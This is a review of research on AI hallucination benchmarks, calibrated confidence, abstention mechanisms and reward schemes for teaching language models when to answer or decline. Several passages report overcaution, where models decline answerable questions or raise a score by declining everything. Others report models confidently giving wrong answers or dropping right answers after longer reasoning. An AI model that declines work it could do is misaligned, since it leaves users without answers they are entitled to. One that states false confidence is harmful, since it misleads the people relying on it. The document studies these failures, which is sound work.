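Claude Opus 5.5 answered about seven percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers and scored six points lower.

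The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on the company's statement that only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy, which places Astra between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. With a hallucination rate of 59%, Astra would need to answer about 71% of the questions correctly to match Carbon's score, so the high rate doesn't show which of the two did better.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score even though it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not get right. There were few such questions, so it was wrong on only about 12% of all questions. Leaving partial answers aside, its selective accuracy was about 87%, compared with 79% for Opus 5.5, 93% for Carbon and 96% for Argon, though Argon answered only about half of the questions.

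The company's October article gives Carbon's hallucination rate as 11%, while Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported 4.2% on 13 November without naming an effort setting. Both figures are for version 1.1, so the change of version can't explain the gap. The effort setting probably does, because the 11% is for high effort and the company's leaderboard lists Carbon at medium effort with 4%, the lowest rate of any model. If so, Carbon was more likely to give a wrong answer when it reasoned for longer. The rate alone doesn't show whether it also gave enough additional right answers to make up for the additional wrong ones. More effort did help Claude Fable 5.2. Between its high and maximum settings, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and the Net Score from 64 to 67, so the share of wrong answers did not increase.

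The version of the test matters too. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, before version 1.1, reported a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% for Argon at high effort. Four weeks later, on version 1.1, its hallucination rate was 4% and its accuracy 48%. The hallucination rate of an older OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, fell only from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis changed both the questions and the grader, so it isn't clear why Argon's rate fell so far.

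### How the ranking depends on the penalty

A one-point penalty suits a user for whom a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good. The next table applies other penalties to the same results for the four models with published scores. The thresholds come from Kalai and colleagues' scheme, which pairs one with each penalty.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Fable 5.2 | Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
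|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 58 | 65 | 48 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67 | 54 | 48 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 43 | 45 | 14 | 42 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −29 | 18 | −88 | 30 |

At a penalty of 3, the scores of Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon are too close to rank from the rounded published figures. At a penalty of 9, Argon has the highest score of the four, although it has the lowest under the official rule. Fable 5.2 would have scored higher at that penalty by declining every question.

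These figures are based on the assumption that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty. If the instructions stated a penalty of 9 points, the models would probably abstain more often, though perhaps not often enough, as in Kalai and colleagues' experiment.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a change in the opposite direction. They say a future version could deduct only half a point per mistake, so that a model that declines everything would not rank so high. This would lower the threshold to one third, which might suit someone looking for leads to check but is hard to defend for health and law, two of the six fields.

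Like Kalai and colleagues' scheme, the test gives every wrong answer the same penalty, however serious the mistake. One question in the grading instructions is about when a feature first appeared in NumPy, a software library. The right answer is version 1.5.0, and "1.5" counts as incorrect. Naming the wrong county for a farm in an Arkansas court case also counts as incorrect, and both answers lose one point. However, some answers that lack detail are graded "partially correct" and avoid the penalty.

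### What a low or high rate means

A model can lower its hallucination rate just by declining to answer more often, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A low rate is therefore useful only if the model also gets many questions right. The third-lowest rate on the version 1.1 leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters and is very small by current standards.

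A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is a bad judge of its own knowledge. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. Under the one-point penalty, it should answer all of them. On average it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a score of 20. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because it gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on every question it doesn't get right. If it declined all 100, its hallucination rate and its score would both be zero. The test doesn't measure how confident models are, so it can't distinguish reasonable risks like these from overconfidence.

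A model's hallucination rate can even rise when it learns something. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 9, roughly as Fable 5.2 did. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of the 9 questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, though it makes no more mistakes than before.

This affects the Intelligence Index, which does not use the Net Score. Accuracy contributes up to 10 of the index's 100 points, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. In the example, the newly learned answer adds 0.1 points for accuracy but removes about 0.14 through the higher hallucination rate, so the model's index score falls slightly. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for not hallucinating, while one that answered everything and got 40% right would get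 only 4 for accuracy. The Net Score, by contrast, would rise by one point for the newly learned answer and would give no points for declining every question.

### Recall in different subjects and with tools

An overall score can be a poor guide to a particular subject. In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in the combined science field. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, so the scores are weaker evidence of how well models perform in other languages or legal systems. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favour models from the same family.

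Because the models have no tools, the test measures only what they can recall. Many deployed assistants can search the web, so when they recognize that they don't know something, they could search before deciding whether to decline. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may be well suited to this, since they could pass the questions they can't answer to an outside tool. The test does not check whether a model would search at the right moment or recognize that a search had failed.

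## Experiments on whether models act on their own confidence

AA-Omniscience doesn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether models abstain because their confidence is low or because a question merely looks difficult. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured the models' confidence, offered the option to abstain, altered the confidence inside one model, and told the models what confidence threshold to use.

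The main results cover OpenAI's GPT-4o and three open models: Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. None of them is recent. Each model had to reply with a single number and no reasoning, so the results concern factual recall and may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

### Measuring confidence, then offering abstention

Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, the models had to pick an option, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice. These probabilities were too high, so the researchers corrected them by temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant. They chose the constant so that confidence matched accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

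The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry". They did not mention a confidence threshold. To find out whether the models applied one anyway, the researchers fitted a curve that uses a model's confidence in the first phase, when it could not abstain, to predict its chance of abstaining in the second.

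For Gemma, the curve passes through 50% at a confidence of about 38.6%. This is its implicit threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues give 38.6% in a figure and 38.4% in their text, and the published coefficients support the lower value. For a question of average difficulty, they give

(2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66)/5.575 = 0.384.

Here 0.66 is the average difficulty score, the share of GPT-4o's repeated attempts that were right. By the same curve, Gemma's abstention rate rises gradually as its confidence falls, from about 36% at ten points above the threshold to 64% at ten points below.

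Gemma's threshold of 38.6% is not far above the 25% accuracy of blind guessing among four options, so Gemma answered many questions on which it had only a little information. By the general threshold formula, with no credit for abstaining, that threshold would be right if the penalty for a mistake were about 0.6 points. GPT-4o's threshold of 77% would be right if the penalty were about 3.3 points.

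| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when allowed to | Implicit threshold | Weight on confidence in the fourth phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38.6% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74.2% | 1.05 |

In GPT-4o, confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as question difficulty, wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia did. But confidence alone predicted individual abstentions only loosely, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

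A model that abstains when its confidence is low does not necessarily withhold mainly wrong answers. GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, but only 30.0% of all questions. More than half of its abstentions therefore probably replaced right answers.

The researchers also asked each model to rate its own answer in a separate step, on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected probabilities did. But in all four models they helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities, so the models' abstentions depended partly on the ratings, which were worse at identifying errors.

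### Changing the confidence

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers used activation steering, which meant altering Gemma's internal activations while it answered 500 of the questions. They selected 50 other questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the weak-preference average from the strong-preference average. Adding this difference to the activations on a new question makes them more like those of a confident answer, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

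Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how often Gemma abstained at a given confidence.

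This is good evidence that the altered activations control abstention. It is weaker evidence about confidence in the answer alone, because the researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining. The difference between the groups may also reflect a general tendency to abstain.

Steering mostly changed how many questions Gemma answered. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% of them and got 53.7% of those right. With the strongest push towards low confidence, it answered 33.5% and got 59.2% of those right. Per hundred questions, the second setting gave about 29 fewer wrong answers but about 30 fewer right ones. This is partly because Gemma's activations contained little information about whether its answers were right. In the first phase, a probe trained on them ranked a right answer above a wrong one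 only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

### Instructing a threshold

In the fourth phase, models were told to estimate their probability of being right without writing it down, answer if that probability was above a stated threshold, and otherwise pass the question to an all-knowing "oracle". The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

With the wording that worked for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results in this phase therefore come from a prompt that the researchers selected because it produced abstentions.

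They then estimated the instructed threshold at which Gemma would be equally likely to answer or abstain, given its confidence in the first phase. Apart from an adjustment for question difficulty, the result is

**switching threshold = 1.0 + 0.66 × confidence,**

with both quantities in percent. If a model followed the instruction exactly, the two would be equal and the weight on confidence would be 1. Gemma's weight of 0.66 means that a 20-point rise in confidence raises its switching threshold by only about 13 points, so it gave its own confidence too little weight relative to the instructed threshold.

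Kumaran and colleagues estimate that when Gemma is 80% confident, it switches from answering to abstaining once the confidence it is told to require exceeds about 53.5%. Adjusting for difficulty raises that threshold by about nine points for an average question, to about 62%. Gemma would therefore still usually abstain if told to answer only when more than 70% confident, even though its confidence was 80%.

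Gemma thus answered readily when the instructions gave no number, but was too cautious at high confidence when they gave one. However, the later prompt also offered an oracle's answer, which justifies a higher threshold under the general formula.

GPT-4o had the opposite weighting, 1.80, and a strong general tendency to abstain. At 80% confidence, its switching threshold was about 46%. DeepSeek's weight was close to 1, but its switch from answering to abstaining was very gradual. All the models responded to the instructed threshold, but none followed it exactly.

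### How abstention works inside a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported finding part of a mechanism for abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They approximated the model with a more interpretable one built from features, which are units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then tested the resulting explanations by changing the features' activity in the original model.

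When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no definite record of such a person. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default for any user request. When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball" because features associated with familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

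The same mechanism can produce a hallucination when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were weakly active, which reduced the activity of the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

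This explanation is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues found their method informative on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable questions, questions with no definite answer, and questions whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its highest score for a word that would begin an answer with its highest score for a word that would begin an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the higher score correctly predicted whether the model went on to answer.

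To find which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head (a part that moves information between words) and to each block that processes information at a single word. They trained the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the others. Then they applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of each model's parts.

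The parts of the model that promote answering tend to come earlier than those that promote abstaining. In the first 60% to 70% of the model, there were at least twice as many answering parts as abstaining parts. The later parts often push towards abstention too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining parts even a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

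Modestly amplifying the parts that promote abstention mainly made the models answer less. The share of unanswerable questions they answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate classifier that used the circuit's activity as input did better, raising the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points to 81.4% and cutting unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%. These figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered also fell, to about 25%.

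On two sets of questions it had not trained on, the classifier also made correct decisions 6.9 points more often than the models did on their own. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, the errors that Kumaran and colleagues measured. The circuit may help a model recognize that it lacks a fact without helping it recognize that it has recalled one incorrectly.

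### A reward for accurate confidence

Kalai and colleagues' proposal suggests training a model to abstain by stating a threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with randomly drawn thresholds in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model often declined to answer even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer loses no points.

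They therefore asked the model for an answer and a stated confidence, q, and left the decision to a fixed rule that releases the answer if q is at least the threshold, t. They no longer show the model a threshold, and its reward is the average of what it would earn across all possible thresholds.

Wu and colleagues rescale the points so that the penalty doesn't grow without limit as the threshold t approaches 1, which keeps the average finite. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If the true chance of being right is p, answering has an expected value of 2p − 1, which exceeds 2t − 1 exactly when p is above t. Rescaling therefore doesn't change the best decision at each threshold.

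Now let t take every value between 0 and 1 with equal weight. The rule releases the answer at thresholds below q, which make up a share q of the total, and abstains at the rest. The abstentions contribute

∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = q − q².

If the answer is right, the released part contributes q, for a total of 2q − q². If it is wrong, the released part contributes −q, for a total of −q². Both cases fit one formula, in which v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

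**reward = v − (q − v)².**

The squared term is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The model gains a point for being right and loses more the further its stated confidence is from what happened. Its expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The p² term also rewards it for being right more often.

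Suppose a model is right on six of ten questions and states the same confidence for all of them.

| Stated confidence | Reward per right answer | Reward per wrong answer | Total for six right and four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.0 |

Raising the stated confidence from 60% to 90% gains 0.15 points on each right answer but loses 0.45 on each wrong one. Over the ten questions, the gains total 0.9 and the losses 1.8, for a net loss of 0.9. Understating confidence by 30 points produces the same net loss.

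Besides weighting all thresholds equally, Wu and colleagues tried a version that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

### Results in mathematics and on factual questions

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, 100 very hard competition problems. The table compares the trained model with the same model before training and after ordinary right-or-wrong training, and with GPT-5. The ranking column shows how often a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one. In the last column, a decision is correct if a confidence threshold of 0.5 releases a right answer or withholds a wrong one.

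| Model | Right if it always answers | Ranking | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 72% | 33.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 79% | 38.8% |
| Brier reward | 39.5% | 90% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 71% | 71.8% |

The Brier reward did more than make the model answer less often. The model solved at least as many problems as it did after ordinary training, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. It made correct decisions 78.2% of the time, compared with the 60.5% it would have reached by declining every problem.

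When both models could abstain, GPT-5 still gave more right answers for each wrong one than the small model did, although the small model improved far more on Wu and colleagues' main measure. That measure is how much a model's ratio of right to wrong answers improves when it can abstain, averaged over all thresholds. The small model's ratio rose from about 0.65 to 1.5, while GPT-5's rose from about 2.1 to 2.6.

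Wu and colleagues tested the model on SimpleQA without further training to see whether the gains carried over to another subject. It got only 5.8% of the questions right. Its ranking improved from 56% before training to 70%, and its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.82 to 0.46. That error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but considerably worse than Grok 4's 0.31 and GPT-5's 0.10, though they describe it as on a par with both Gemini and Grok.

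The improvement carried over, but the model was still far from safe to use on these questions. At a threshold of 0.5, 54% of its decisions to answer or decline were correct, whereas 94% would have been correct if it had declined every question. It must have answered at least 40% of the questions incorrectly, down from about 80% or more before training.

### Rewarding the order of the answers

A model can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can select its better answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues therefore reward a model for giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones (*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, ICML 2026).

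One training method pools the model's attempts at many questions and ranks them from least to most confident, using the confidence the model stated. Each attempt gets a weight that increases with its rank. The reward is the weight if the answer is right and the negative of the weight if it is wrong. With five attempts, the weights are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28, so the penalty for a wrong answer is more than eleven times as large at the top rank as at the bottom. The actual training ranked 1,536 attempts at a time.

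RLCR, one of the methods they compared it with, uses the reward that Wu and colleagues derived. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy is measured on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence. The other subjects include mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training reward | Calibration error, trained subject | Accuracy, trained subject | Accuracy, other subjects |
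|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 46.0% | 59.1% |
| Right or wrong | 0.56 | 45.5% | 52.6% |
| Brier | 0.05 | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 66.0% | 62.0% |

The Brier reward gave the best calibration, and the ranking reward gave the most accurate selection of which answers to release. On questions that all three trained models got right, the Brier-trained model stated an average confidence of 45%, compared with 39% on questions they all got wrong. The ranking-trained model's averages were 89% and 52%. The models had similar accuracy when they had to answer everything, so the ranking reward helped mainly by improving selection. On other subjects, the ranking reward gained only about three points over the untrained model, but the other two rewards made selection worse than it was without training.

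Luo and colleagues chose a threshold for these uncalibrated confidences using scored questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. The models got 57% to 59% of questions right when they answered everything. On the test questions, the ranking-trained model reached 78.9% accuracy but answered only about 38 of 1,273 (3.0%). The Brier-trained model answered about 18 and got 72.2% of them right, so the difference in accuracy depends on very few answers.

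The ranking-trained model met the target with a threshold of 100%, so it answered only when it stated complete certainty, and it was wrong on about a fifth of those questions. Meeting a strict target in an unfamiliar subject still meant declining nearly every question.

### Training to abstain compared with an outside threshold

*TruthRL* (2025) uses a simpler reward, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model trained with this reward kept abstaining on some questions. Under a right-or-wrong reward, which scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer, abstention quickly fell almost to zero.

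Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* whether such training improves the decision to abstain or the answers themselves. They compared methods at the same coverage, so no method could look better just by answering fewer questions. At a fixed coverage, a system can make fewer errors only by getting more answers right or by choosing better which answers to withhold.

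Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it abstains on 40, including 34 it would have gotten wrong. Of the 60 answers it gives, 16 are wrong, which is an error rate of 27%. If training also corrects three of those 16 answers, the error rate falls to 22%, even though the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar. Of the questions the TruthRL models abstained on, the original model had got an average of 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for an outside check that measured how much several answers sampled from the original model differed in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered the error rate by about five points. TruthRL therefore reduces errors at a given coverage, but apparently not by teaching the model to abstain better than an outside check does.

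TruthRL also gave little control over how often models answered. Zhang and colleagues retrained models with it, giving −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points for abstaining. By the general formula, these rewards correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so coverage, the share of questions answered, should have fallen considerably as the reward rose. It varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and test. In the ninth, which used Llama 3.1 8B, coverage instead rose from 38% with a reward of −0.5 to 46% with a reward of 0.5.

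An alternative, TAPS, trains the model only to answer correctly and leaves abstention to a separate confidence check with an adjustable threshold. The best version uses a probe trained after the model's own training. This order matters because training for accuracy sometimes made the model's own confidence signals worse, especially in Llama, while a newly trained probe remained about as useful as before.

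Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TAPS with a probe had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL at the same coverage, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. That average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on which the error rate was about five points lower. On the other two models, TAPS did slightly worse. TAPS had a larger lead over R-Tuning and UCPO, two other ways of training models to abstain, with error rates 8.1 and 9.4 points lower, respectively.

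TAPS reduces errors in both ways. In 81 of 90 comparisons at equal coverage, the model trained for accuracy had a lower error rate than the untrained model with the same confidence check. An operator can then change the threshold without retraining, whereas TruthRL needs a new training run for each setting and may still end up with nearly the same coverage. All the tests used short factual questions, so they do not show whether either method's gains carry over to other kinds of task.

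## Hard questions under a fixed reasoning budget

A model can often improve its answer to a hard mathematics problem by reasoning for longer, so someone has to decide how much reasoning to allow as well as whether the model should answer or abstain. Earlier tests required an answer to every question. They showed that longer reasoning produced more right answers, but not whether it helped a model recognize which of its answers were right. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, varied the reasoning budget and the confidence threshold together.

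### Varying the budget and the threshold together

The experiment used two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, both far weaker than current ones. They attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The reasoning budget ranged from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100.

Jurayj and colleagues used a technique called budget forcing to make each model use exactly its budget. A reasoning model normally writes a special marker to end its trace and then gives its answer. If a model produced the marker early, the software replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model kept reasoning. When the budget ran out, the software inserted the marker itself, and the model had to answer from what it had written so far.

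The researchers then read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. They added the logarithms of these probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities themselves. If the three digits of an answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the confidence is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.94.

The system releases this answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withholds it at 0.95. The experiment used both thresholds and a threshold of zero, at which the system answers everything.

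Multiplying token probabilities works here because all the answers have the same number of tokens. If lengths differed, longer answers would get lower confidence just because more probabilities were multiplied. Chen and Li (2026) show in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* that this can be misleading. When they summed the log probabilities over a model's whole written answer, including its explanation, right answers looked less certain than wrong ones 89% of the time in one test.

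Jurayj and colleagues scored a right answer as 1 and an abstention as 0, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer across three settings. "Exam Odds" deduct nothing, "Jeopardy Odds" deduct 1 point and "High-Stakes Odds" deduct 20. The general formula gives confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5 and about 0.95 for these settings.

With no confidence threshold, both models became more accurate at a similar pace as the budget grew. With a threshold of 0.95, they answered few problems at short budgets but got a very high share of those right. At longer budgets, they answered more problems, but their selective accuracy was lower. A longer budget lets a model become confident about problems it would otherwise have left unanswered, and it gets a larger share of these wrong, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models reasoned worse.

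R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers rose with the budget, even though it also found more of them. s1-32B separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly. Despite this difference, the two models scored about the same under Exam Odds. Under Jeopardy Odds, a threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores, and R1-32B did much better than s1-32B at the larger budgets. Jurayj and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report scores under both sets of odds.

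The experiment is more a demonstration than a precise measurement. It uses 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, and selective accuracy at a strict threshold and a short budget depends on a handful of answers.

### Why the best budget depends on the price of an error

Suppose a system with a fixed confidence threshold attempts 30 problems at three budgets.

| Budget | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 20 |
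|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 0 | 22 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Medium | 13 | 2 | 15 | 13 | 11 | −27 |
| Long | 16 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 9 | −124 |

The long budget scores best when wrong answers carry no penalty, the medium one when each wrong answer loses a point, and the short one when each loses 20. Moving from the medium budget to the long one adds three right answers and five wrong ones, which raises the score only if the penalty is below 0.6 points. Moving from short to medium adds five right answers and two wrong ones, which raises the score only if the penalty is below 2.5 points. The operator could also raise the confidence threshold along with the budget, but this helps only if the model is more confident in the additional right answers than in the additional wrong ones.

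Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured this effect with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, averaging over 64 runs. After every 1,000 tokens of reasoning, they made the model give a provisional answer and recorded the lowest probability of any token in it. The system gave its final answer once that probability reached 99%.

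| Penalty per wrong answer | Best budget (tokens) | Score at the best budget | Score at 31,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,000 | 13.98 | 13.98 |
| 0.25 | 15,000 | 11.18 | 10.28 |
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 9.42 | 6.59 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 6.91 | −0.78 |

Even a quarter-point penalty halved the best budget. Judging from the scores, the system gave about 14 right answers and 15 wrong ones at 31,000 tokens, so under a one-point penalty it would have done slightly better by abstaining on everything. Part of the decline at the end comes from the setup of the comparison, because Nogueira and colleagues also counted answers still below 99% when the budget ran out. The best budgets, 11,000 to 15,000 tokens, come well before that point. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which made only about four mistakes at the full budget, the best budget fell less, from 26,000 tokens to 20,000.

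### When the answer stops changing

A natural rule is to keep reasoning until the answer settles, and to abstain if the budget runs out first. An answer can settle when it stays the same as one reasoning trace grows longer, or when several independent attempts reach it. Agreement within one trace is weaker evidence, because each new line builds on the earlier ones and the model may only be repeating itself. Independent attempts don't build on each other, but they still share the model's gaps and misconceptions.

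*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) tested a rule that stops a model's reasoning once its provisional answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. The models answered questions about images. Stopping after five unchanged steps cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two cut it to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. The rule saved computation with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't make the answers more reliable.

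Growing confidence can mislead in the same way. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the average certainty of provisional answers started between 0.2 and 0.4 and rose towards 1.0, but the DeepSeek model's count of right answers had begun to level off at about 10,000 tokens. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that further reasoning mostly reinforced a conclusion the model had already reached. In an extreme case from Chen and Li, a model assigned a probability above 99.999% to a wrong whole number when the right answer was 6.

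The probability of the final answer does not reflect uncertainty in the text leading up to it. Chen and Li therefore scored each response by averaging over the least expected tenth of the tokens in its explanation and answer. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, this score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the probability of the final answer alone.

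### Right answers lost by reasoning for longer

A model can also change its answer after settling on one. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models as Jurayj and colleagues on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with a budget of up to 16,000 tokens.

| Budget (tokens) | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
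| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Most of the gain comes in the first few thousand tokens. The decline at the end is small, about half a problem out of 60 for R1-32B and one problem for s1-32B. On 198 graduate-level science questions, R1-32B's accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a drop of about five questions.

Overall accuracy shows only the net effect of right answers gained and lost, so Zhou and colleagues also tracked individual answers. They read 80 cases in which R1-32B had dropped a right answer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. In one of these, it had correctly counted 220 arrangements by 4,000 tokens, then decided that it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In 16 cases it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the other 10 the text became repetitive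 and unfocused.

These cases are good evidence that such reversals occur, but Zhou and colleagues' counts don't reliably show how often. From about 7,000 tokens onwards, they count more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If that were right, accuracy should have fallen from that point, but their figures show it rising until 12,000 tokens.

Budget forcing might also cause some of the reversals, since inserting "Wait" could prompt a model to doubt a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found a similar decline in accuracy among long traces that R1-32B produced without budget forcing. But harder problems also lead to longer traces, so this comparison can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. *Know When to Stop* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing traces of similar length. It analysed 960 attempts at AIME 2024 by a small model, Nemotron-4B, and found more unproductive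 self-reflection in the wrong ones. Even so, a model may reflect more because it is already struggling with the problem.

Caldarella and colleagues let a model reason normally, without inserting "Wait", then cut its trace after each line and made it answer from that point. This showed whether a model that ended with a wrong answer would have given the right one if stopped earlier.

| Model and questions | Right at the end | Right at some point | Right answer lost |
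|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3, GPQA (science) | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA (science) | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |

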